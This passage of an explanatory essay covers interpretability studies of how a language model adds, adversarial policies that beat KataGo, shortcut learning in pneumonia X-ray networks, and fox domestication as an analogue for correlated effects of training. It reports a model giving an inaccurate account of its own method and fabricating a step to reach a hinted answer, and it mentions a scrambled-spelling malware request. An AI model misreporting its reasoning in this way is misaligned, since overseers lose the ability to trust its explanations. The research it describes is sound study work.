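The evidence from inside trained networks is mixed so far. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network had learned many narrow rules, including one that applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 were occupied. But Sheppard and colleagues point to orderly structures found in language models for counting, colours and the days of the week. They suggest that a model's representations may be more unified for topics with plenty of training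 data and more fractured where data is scarce.

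## How a language model adds two numbers

Tracing how a large language model produces a single answer is one way to find out whether its mechanisms are orderly or fractured. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how a model added 36 and 59. They found that it estimated the size of the answer along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools.

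### Why predicting text calls for addition

Nobody programs addition into a language model. If a training document contains "36+59=95", gradient descent strengthens whatever in the network makes 95 more probable after the equals sign. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions that one might expect the model to have memorised a huge table of sums or learned the longhand method. Either mechanism would give a low loss.

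Developers then train the model further with a different loss, partly by using a second model to reward the kind of answers they want. This makes the model more useful, but it doesn't specify a method of addition either. The training text includes many explanations of carrying, but a model can learn to reproduce them without using the same steps to add.

To predict the next word well, a language model often has to work out later words too. Chris Olah, who leads this research at Anthropic, gives an example in a comment reproduced under *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* on the forum LessWrong. If the model is asked what to call someone who studies the stars, it must already have selected "astronomer" to begin its answer with "An" instead of "A". The researchers found the same thing over a longer span in rhyming couplets. Before the model started a line that had to rhyme with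 "grab it", parts of it representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers activated a different word at that point in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time.

### A readable stand-in for part of the network

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

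The units of a language model are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to replace the units, but not attention. It receives the same inputs as the units and learns to reproduce their outputs.

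It does this with its own units, called *features*. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token. Training minimized the error in reproducing the original outputs plus a penalty for using many features at once. The penalty encourages each feature to have a narrow role, which the researchers identify by looking at the texts that activate it.

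The copy is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction for whatever the features miss. They also fix the attention proportions at the original model's values. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though nobody can interpret the corrections.

With attention fixed, the total input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier parts. Suppose a feature for "ends in 6" has an activity of 4 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. If another feature contributes 3 and the later feature becomes active only above 4, both contributions are necessary. The researchers trace these contributions back from the answer to produce an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features drive which others. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a program removes those with little influence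 on the answer, and the researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers test the graph by changing the original model's activity. For example, when they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento.

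### The two paths to 95

To check what the features do, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active, with one number along each axis. A feature that responds to a certain total appears as a diagonal line, and one that responds to particular last digits appears as a regular grid.

For 36 + 59, the main steps were these:

| Path | What the combining feature detects | What it leads to |
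|---|---|---|
| Size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The closest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. The estimate can therefore be slightly wrong and still lead to the right answer. The model also doesn't need to carry the ten from 6 + 9 = 15, because the last-digit path gives only the 5 and the estimate of the whole sum already includes the ten. Anthropic's plain-language account describes two paths, while the technical paper divides the estimate into a rougher and a more precise one.

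The combining features are needed because of a limit on what a single unit can compute. Suppose one feature received the two numbers directly and had to be active whenever they added up to 5. It would have to respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. But its total input is just one contribution from the first number plus one from the second, so

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If both inputs on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature will wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, such as a feature for one particular pair of last digits.

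To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of one group of features at a time. Suppressing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added two numbers ending in 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" changed it to 91, although two numbers ending in 6 would have given 92. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

The answer of 98 is consistent with carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The better evidence against carrying is that suppressing a last digit disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact, whereas in the school method the tens digit depends on the result from the ones column. Suppressing the rough sizes of the two numbers disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path. The two paths are therefore modular to a considerable degree, although nobody designed them that way.

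### The same step in a bibliography

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that one beginning at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a list of references, the feature was active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

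This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis about fractured representations, because the model uses at least one step of addition across very different subjects. The researchers found similar sharing between languages. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had labelled as multilingual were active in all three cases. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

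But the number of features is an unreliable measure of how unified a model is. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Features for "during" became more specialised as the researchers made the stand-in larger, so some of the apparent fragmentation may come from the stand-in.

It is also unclear how the model detects that a citation calls for addition. A LessWrong commenter raised a harder case, in which a model must infer from examples in the prompt that addition is needed. Information passes through the layers in one direction, so the features that perform the final addition cannot have been used earlier in the same pass to test whether addition fits the examples. The model may have several copies of its adding mechanism at different depths, or it may solve such problems another way.

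### What the model says it did

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to answer 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had found the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. When they traced how the model had produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each ability. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, which usually describe carrying, but it learned to add because gradient descent strengthened whatever produced correct answers. Nothing in this process ensured that the explanation would match the mechanism. The model accurately describes a method that would give 95, but its description is poor evidence of how it reached that answer.

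This doesn't mean the model was lying, because nothing suggests it had access to the real method and concealed it. The model in this example also answered all at once, without writing out the steps. If a model writes out the columns and the carried 1, it then predicts the next token from text that includes those digits, so they can affect the result.

Written steps can still be misleading. In another test, the researchers gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentioned that someone had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, though the correct value is about 0.755. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards, dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to lead to the new one. On an easier problem, which required the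 square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, as its written steps claimed, and a wrong hint did not change the final answer.

The model has some internal signals about which questions it can answer. Features that make it decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. It therefore names the sport Michael Jordan plays but declines to answer for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess. These signals may be little more than a guess based on how familiar a name is, but they show that a model's statements about itself can depend on its internal state and not only on imitation of human explanations.

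### Heuristics or waves

In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues gave a different account of arithmetic in language models. They proposed that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each favour certain answers. According to a summary by Ameisen and colleagues, Nikankin's team identified individual neurons that respond to patterns in the two numbers and promote matching results. The rules together favour the correct answer, so no single neuron has to find the sum.

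Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from how models represent numbers and, according to Lindsey and colleagues, showed that one way language models add is by applying the clock method, which adds angles, to numbers arranged along a helix. A helix is a circle stretched into a spiral, so each number has both an angle and a height. If one full turn represents ten, 36 is six-tenths of the way round and 59 is nine-tenths. Adding the angles gives one and a half turns, which is the position for numbers ending in 5, and adding the heights gives the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues add that the representations encoded both size and remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100.

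These two accounts partly describe the same calculation at different levels. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 5 follows a simple rule, but its response also repeats every ten numbers, so it can be described with waves. Ameisen and colleagues found that some of their important features resembled neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark had described as a sum of waves with a threshold applied, and they regard the two approaches as complementary.

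Ameisen and colleagues found that the rules are also connected, in what they call a "graph of heuristics". Features for pairs of digits feed features for properties of the sum, and these feed the answer. Almost none of the features represented the complete answer until the last layers. The researchers found the same structure, though less clearly, in a smaller, 18-layer research model, so it is not unique to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

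The helix is probably not the whole mechanism, because waves cannot describe some features in Claude, such as those for numbers that begin with 95. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the features they identified may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation, and that some less important ones may be by-products of wavelike representations.

The two descriptions also imply different effects of damage. If the rule for 6 plus 9 is a separate part, removing it should mainly affect sums with those last digits, whereas damaging a wave with a period of ten should affect sums with any last digits. Which description to use may depend on which kind of damage one wants to predict, as it did with clocks and pizzas. Differences between models could also explain some of the disagreement, since even small networks trained on the same addition task can use different methods.

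### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in those they explain only a small part of what the model does.

Much of the rest is in the corrections, which Ameisen and colleagues call "dark matter". The features for Claude 3.5 Haiku left a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent on their standard measure. The problem can be much worse on unusual prompts. When the researchers used scrambled spelling to ask for malicious software, the model refused. The graph consisted almost entirely of corrections at the scrambled words, so they could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

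The method also holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so it does not explain how the model computes them. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature for text following "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer, because that part of the calculation took place in the attention patterns.

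Tests of these graphs are less strict than the tests of the modular addition network, which Nanda and colleagues could replace with a formula. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several features at once, check whether the effects go in the predicted direction, and choose the layer where the change has the most effect. The stand-in predicts the effects of such changes fairly well in the next layer, but its errors grow in the layers after that. A graph can therefore get many details wrong even when its main steps are right.

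Human effort is another limit. An experienced researcher can sometimes see the key mechanism in ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture of a successful graph within one or two hours, but then needs more time for tests. Anthropic puts the time at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, while current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Features are also hard to label, even in addition. The researchers first thought that a feature for 6 plus 9 detected sums ending in 5, and they found the mistake only by plotting all 10,000 sums. In most subjects, researchers can't check a feature against every possible case.

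Researchers outside Anthropic can now do this kind of work with *circuit-tracer*, a software package on PyPI that builds attribution graphs and lets users change the features. They can only use it on a model if someone has already trained a stand-in for that model.

### Thoughts a model can put into words

Another Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), examined which of a model's internal states the model could report. It introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that needs no stand-in network. The lens translates the activity in a middle layer into a list of words that this activity makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

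The calculation resembles backpropagation, but instead of the effect on the loss, the researchers measure how a small change in a layer would affect the model's final layer at the same token and all later ones. They average the result over a thousand texts to get one table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. If *h* is the layer's current activity and *W* is the table the model normally uses to turn its final activity into scores for words, then, apart from some rescaling,

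word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

The averaging separates what the model can generally express in words from what happens to affect its words in one text. "Rabbit" will be high on the list if a pattern of activity makes it more likely in many contexts, but an effect limited to a single poem will hardly count.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. When they suppressed the states that the lens detects, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it had much more trouble with complex reasoning that it did not write down. Most of the model's representations lay outside this small set. Gurnee and colleagues compare the set to the *global workspace*, which in one theory of the brain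 makes some information available for speech and deliberate thought while the rest of the brain's processing goes on unnoticed.

This may explain the model's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59. If the features for rough sizes and last digits belong to the automatic processing, the model may be unable to report them and may instead give the explanations it learned from people. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies examined different models.

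The study also gives a reason not to dismiss everything a model says about itself. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations too, although the researchers had not directly trained that behaviour. Suppressing the newly trained states largely removed the improvement. Some of the states a model uses to explain itself therefore also influence what it does.

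The comparison with the brain is more contentious. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, examined the claim in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and the Anthropic team revised its report partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, also concludes that the results do not settle the question.

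In its standard form, the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, which is a more basic limit for anyone studying arithmetic. "Halfway" is easy to detect this way, but "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" is not. Even if no suitable word appears in the list, the model may still have such a state and may be able to describe it.

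## A superhuman Go program with an undiscovered weakness

People usually rely on a system's record rather than working out its mechanism before they use it. Few systems have a better record than KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022, however, researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of their games, even though a beginner can beat that opponent.

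In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 by 19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty. The player who occupies or surrounds more points at the end wins, after a small bonus is added to the second player's score.

### Learning from its own games

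KataGo learns much as DeepMind's AlphaZero did, by playing against itself. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), it starts with random moves and uses no human games or outside strategic knowledge. Its network mainly outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search uses both to explore likely continuations. Programmers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions explored, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

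Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so imitating the search improves the network, which improves the next search.

Apart from a constant factor, the loss for the second output is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the network assigned to the actual result. The loss is 0.01 if the network gave the eventual winner a 99 per cent chance, and 4.6 if it gave the winner a 1 per cent chance.

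A single win or loss gives little information about which of a game's many moves were good. Wu therefore also trained the network to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board, so that a mistake about one corner produces an error in that corner. KataGo also receives some facts calculated by ordinary code, such as the number of liberties a group has. These additions contain human knowledge of Go, but none of them is a strategy.

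Wu's main training run took 19 days and 4.2 million games. Later versions trained for much longer, and the one the researchers attacked in 2022 had learned from about 57 million games.

### An opponent trained against one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent for KataGo in nearly the same way that KataGo was trained, with two main differences. First, the opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Second, its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

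The opponent started with random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. Its training therefore began against early versions of KataGo that did not search, and moved on to stronger ones as the opponent started to win.

The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. The opponent won 99.9 per cent of games, but only when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

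Wang and colleagues repeated the training against this protected version, and the new opponent found a more serious weakness. With the passing rule removed again, the opponent won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. They estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. Even at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training this opponent took 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

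The opponent is nevertheless a poor player. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it, and in a month of public play on a Go server it ranked at about beginner level. Ratings are usually calculated on the assumption that someone who beats a strong player will also beat a weak one. But the opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the opponent, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### The encircled group

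To win, the opponent gets KataGo to surround a small group that looks lost with stones that eventually join up in a ring. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could still have saved its ring with a simple move more than 100 moves after the encirclement began. They think a person who had played for only a few months might have found that move.

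For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. That estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program then available on the same server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method to beat several other superhuman Go programs.

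Wang and colleagues report an explanation suggested by Wu. Information about liberties may pass from stone to stone through the network's layers. In a ring, this information would return to where it started. The network has no way to detect that it has already counted those liberties, so it would count them again and rate the ring as very safe.

To test whether the ring shape itself mattered, the researchers changed the colour of one stone. This broke a ring without changing who was winning or which groups could survive, yet KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. A few sets of units in the 26th layer also responded very differently to the two positions. This shows that the ring affects the evaluation, but not that the network counts liberties twice, and the error may begin in an earlier layer.

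### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original opponent could not win any of 400 games against a KataGo that searched before each move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47 per cent of games by using a slightly different ring.

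Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of this repair, along with two other repairs. In one, they alternated over nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest opponent and training the opponent to beat the new KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from nearby points, with a transformer, whose attention can connect distant points directly. This change might have removed the weakness if it came from passing information between neighbouring points.

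| Repair | Games lost to a newly trained opponent | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2023 | 47 per cent | 4,096 |
| More of these positions, May 2024 | 56 per cent | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42 per cent | 65,536 |
| Transformer | 78 per cent | 65,536 |

The transformer was somewhat weaker than KataGo. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. It had never trained on KataGo's games, yet it lost a few games even to the original opponent.

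The repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to any of the opponents it had trained against, and one new opponent that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But nearly all the reliable new attacks still used rings. A person would find the differences between them minor and each about equally easy to defend against. In one exception, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions.

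In *All of polytope's Comments + Replies*, a collection of LessWrong forum posts, a KataGo developer points out that ring fights can take an enormous number of forms. Chance may largely determine which form a new opponent finds, so training against that form does not cover the rest.

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, which would require ways to find them with less computing power. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which looks for situations where a given player fails and doesn't need to train an opponent to find them. The figures in the table describe networks from 2023 and 2024, and later versions of KataGo may resist these attacks better.

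### Why self-play missed it

Large rings are rare in normal play. If one position in 100,000 contained a ring that KataGo misjudged with a loss of 4.6 (the frequency is invented), these positions would add less than 0.00005 to the average loss. A way of judging groups that fails only on large rings therefore adds almost nothing to the average training loss.

A second drawback of self-play is that both sides have the same weakness. If KataGo wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, the copy playing against it probably does too and doesn't attack. The ring survives, and the result of the game appears to confirm the mistake. Tseng and colleagues likewise suspect that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration. They rule out convolutional networks as the sole cause, but not a more general problem with deep learning.

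Robby's table had a similar gap, because selection never tested its entries for situations that could not occur in the ordinary grid. But rarity cannot fully explain KataGo's weakness, since the repaired networks trained on many rings and still lost to new ones. This suggests that they learned to handle particular kinds of ring rather than the general rule that a beginner picks up quickly.

### What a clean record rules out

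If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the probability that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even an unreliable system will sometimes pass them all by luck. The usual convention is to reject any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

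After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3 per cent. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A short record is much weaker evidence than it seems. ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, but by the exact formula its true loss rate in such games could still be as high as 14 per cent.

The bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the trials. For example, the repaired KataGo of May 2023 lost none of 400 games to the original opponent, so the bound on its loss rate against that opponent was 0.75 per cent. It then lost 47 per cent of its games to the retrained opponent, to which the bound did not apply.

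Playing more ordinary games would have been a slow way to discover the weakness. If a ring decided one ordinary game in 100,000, a test of 1,000 games would have a 99 per cent chance of including none decided that way. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it this way. Their opponent program found the weakness because training it to win led it to keep steering games towards positions that KataGo misjudged.

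### Pneumonia and hospitals

Systems can also fail without an opponent when conditions change. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University.

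About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the NIH. A network that could identify where an image came from would therefore have a useful clue to the diagnosis without using any information from the lungs. The researchers measured how useful this clue was with the AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. Sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86, whereas guessing gives 0.5.

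A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.93 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana. Other networks could identify which hospital had taken an image in more than 99.9 per cent of cases.

To check whether the networks used this clue, Zech and colleagues selected training images so that the rate of pneumonia was either the same at both hospitals or ten times as high at one of them. With the tenfold difference, the networks did better on new images from the same hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. They had learned to do something other than what their designers wanted, and this raised their scores on images from the same hospitals.

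Researchers had to relearn this during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* that networks for detecting the disease were accurate on images from sources they had trained on but performed poorly on images from others. The networks could rely on differences between X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* therefore recommends also testing on images from a different source.

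A network's performance can also differ between sets of images from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two such sets, collected over different but overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second. Such tests can reveal a system's dependence on a condition, as Thompson's light bulb did for temperature, but only if someone thinks to vary that condition.

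People often illustrate this problem with a story about tanks. The army supposedly trained a network to find tanks in photographs, and it seemed to work well until someone noticed that it had learned to recognise something like the time of day. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* investigates the story's history and concludes that the events probably never happened. *Detecting Tanks*, which traces early printed versions, quotes one from 1992 that already calls the story a "legend". Networks could plausibly make this mistake, but the X-ray study is much better evidence that they do, because Zech and colleagues varied the suspected cause and measured the effect.

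## Selecting for one trait and changing others: foxes and language models

KataGo and the X-ray networks failed on cases that their training had hardly tested. Training can also change how a system behaves on tasks that were never part of the training. Animal breeders have long known about a similar effect. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that someone who keeps selecting for one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". Geneticists call such a change a *correlated response*, and their equation for it is nearly the same as the one that describes a small step of gradient descent.

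### Forty years of tame foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox that farmers keep for its fur. Many domestic animals have floppy ears, patchy coats or curled tails, and Belyaev suspected that these were side effects of selection for tameness. Trut, who led the experiment after his death, described its first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

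Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month from the age of one month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the experimenters sorted the foxes into classes. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes tolerated handling, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined at people. Tameness was the only criterion for breeding, and in later years no more than 4 or 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females bred. The foxes lived in cages and had only brief, timed contact with people, so that any tameness would come from their genes and not from training.

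By the sixth generation the experimenters had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. Elite foxes made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth and 70 to 80 per cent by the late 1990s.

Other traits changed too. Between the eighth and tenth generations, white patches began to appear on some foxes, often as a star on the face. Floppy ears and rolled tails followed, and after 15 to 20 generations some foxes had shorter legs or misaligned jaws. Most of these traits stayed rare, occurring in anywhere from a few foxes in 10,000 to a few in 100. Less visible changes affected the whole population. After 12 generations, the foxes' blood levels of stress hormones had dropped to little more than half those of a control group. The foxes also matured about a month earlier, and their litters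 were one pup larger on average.

Belyaev proposed that genes that regulate hormones and brain chemistry affect both behaviour and the timing of early development. Newborn fox pups have floppy ears, for instance, so a delay in development could leave adults with floppy ears too. He also found that a single gene, which he named Star, governs the white patches. Trut and a colleague later discovered that this gene makes the precursors of pigment cells reach parts of the embryo's skin two days late, when they may die. This delay explains the patches but not why a tame fox should be more likely to carry the gene.

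### Traits that came with the foxes

Belyaev started with farm foxes, as he and Trut both knew, though popular accounts often say the animals were wild. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced his foxes back to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had been breeding them since the 1880s. In 1928 a Canadian promoter supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry. Records from before his experiment matter because they already mention white patches, occasional floppy ears and a long breeding season.

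A trait that existed before the experiment could still have become more common because of it, so Lord and colleagues also compared how often the traits occurred in the foxes bred for tameness and in unselected farm foxes.

| Trait | Bred for tameness | Unselected | Known earlier in Canada? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
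| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

The floppy ears, probably the most famous result of the experiment, have the weakest support. The difference between selected and unselected foxes is six in 10,000, and "slow" to rise only means that the ears still drooped after three weeks.

The differences in coats and tails are large, but they come from one selected population with few founders, and in a small population a gene can become common by chance. A second population bred in the same way would have helped to rule this out. Lord and colleagues also found no data on whether the tamest foxes within the selected population were the ones with white patches or any of the other traits. In rats bred for tameness, white spotting and tameness are not inherited together. The tails may not be a separate trait, because foxes raise their tails when excited, and a friendly fox is often excited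 by people.

The argument over the critique continues. According to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, Trut disputed it but granted that under 10 per cent of farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. Zeder (2020) also objected to it in *Straw Foxes*. In *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020) called the syndrome "an attractive hypothesis in need of evidence".

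In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues (2020) accepted some of the critics' points about the foxes' origins but thought their criteria were so strict that they excluded changes found in nearly all domestic animals, such as smaller brains. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied that many of the comparisons behind such claims are unsound. One study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which later turned out to descend from domestic horses.

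Biologists also disagree about what would cause the syndrome if it exists. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2021), in *The neural crest/domestication syndrome hypothesis, explained*, attribute it to genetic changes in the neural crest, embryonic cells that develop into pigment cells and many other tissues. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes the rival cause named in its title.

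The fox experiment is strong evidence that selection can change behaviour quickly, and the changes in hormones and breeding are probably connected with the change in behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that selecting for tameness also produces floppy ears. However, there is evidence from other animals that selecting for one trait can change others. Dairy farmers who selected cows for milk yield, for example, also got less fertile cows.

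### The breeder's equation

For a single trait, breeders predict the result of selection with

*R* = *h*²*S*

*S* is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the population's average. The heritability *h*² is the share of the variation that parents reliably pass on, and *R* is the resulting change in the next generation's average. If the parents score 2 points above average and the heritability is 0.35, their offspring will score 0.7 points above the old average.

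A rough calculation makes the foxes' rapid change less surprising. By crossing foxes, fostering pups and transferring embryos, Trut and her colleagues estimated that about 35 per cent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people was genetic. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5 per cent of males average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the tamest 20 per cent of females 1.40. Each parent contributes half, so *S* is 1.73. If all of the genetic variation counts as heritable, *R* is about 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or 6 over ten generations if nothing else changes. Breeding from variation the farm foxes already had could therefore have produced very tame animals within a decade or so, as Lord and colleagues argue.

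The geneticist Russell Lande extended the equation to several traits:

Δ*z* = *Gβ*

Here Δ*z* lists the change in each trait's average, and *β* lists how strongly selection acts on each trait directly. *G* is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. A positive covariance means that animals whose genes raise one trait tend to have genes that raise the other, either because the same genes affect both or because different genes are inherited together.

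Suppose that two traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and that the breeder selects only on the first, so *β* = (0.4, 0). Then

change in trait 1 = 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4

change in trait 2 = 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0 = 0.2

The second trait changes half as much as the first, even though the breeder ignored it. A breeder who noticed this could keep the second trait constant by selecting against it with a strength of −0.2. The first trait would then rise by only 0.3, because selecting against the second trait also limits the first.

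### The same calculation for a network

Suppose a network takes one training step on an input *A*, and we want to know how this affects its output for another input, *B*. Let *f*(*A*) and *f*(*B*) be the two outputs. Let *g*(*A*) be the list of how fast *f*(*A*) changes with each weight, and let *g*(*B*) be the corresponding list for *f*(*B*).

Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to *g*(*A*):

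change in weights = *β* × *g*(*A*)

where *β* is minus the step size times the rate at which the loss changes with *f*(*A*). For a small step, the change in any output is the sum, over all the weights, of the change in each weight times its effect on that output. Therefore

change in *f*(*A*) ≈ *β* × [*g*(*A*) · *g*(*A*)]

change in *f*(*B*) ≈ *β* × [*g*(*B*) · *g*(*A*)]

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This overlap is large if changing the same weights moves both outputs in the same direction, zero if the outputs depend on different weights, and negative if a change that raises one output lowers the other.

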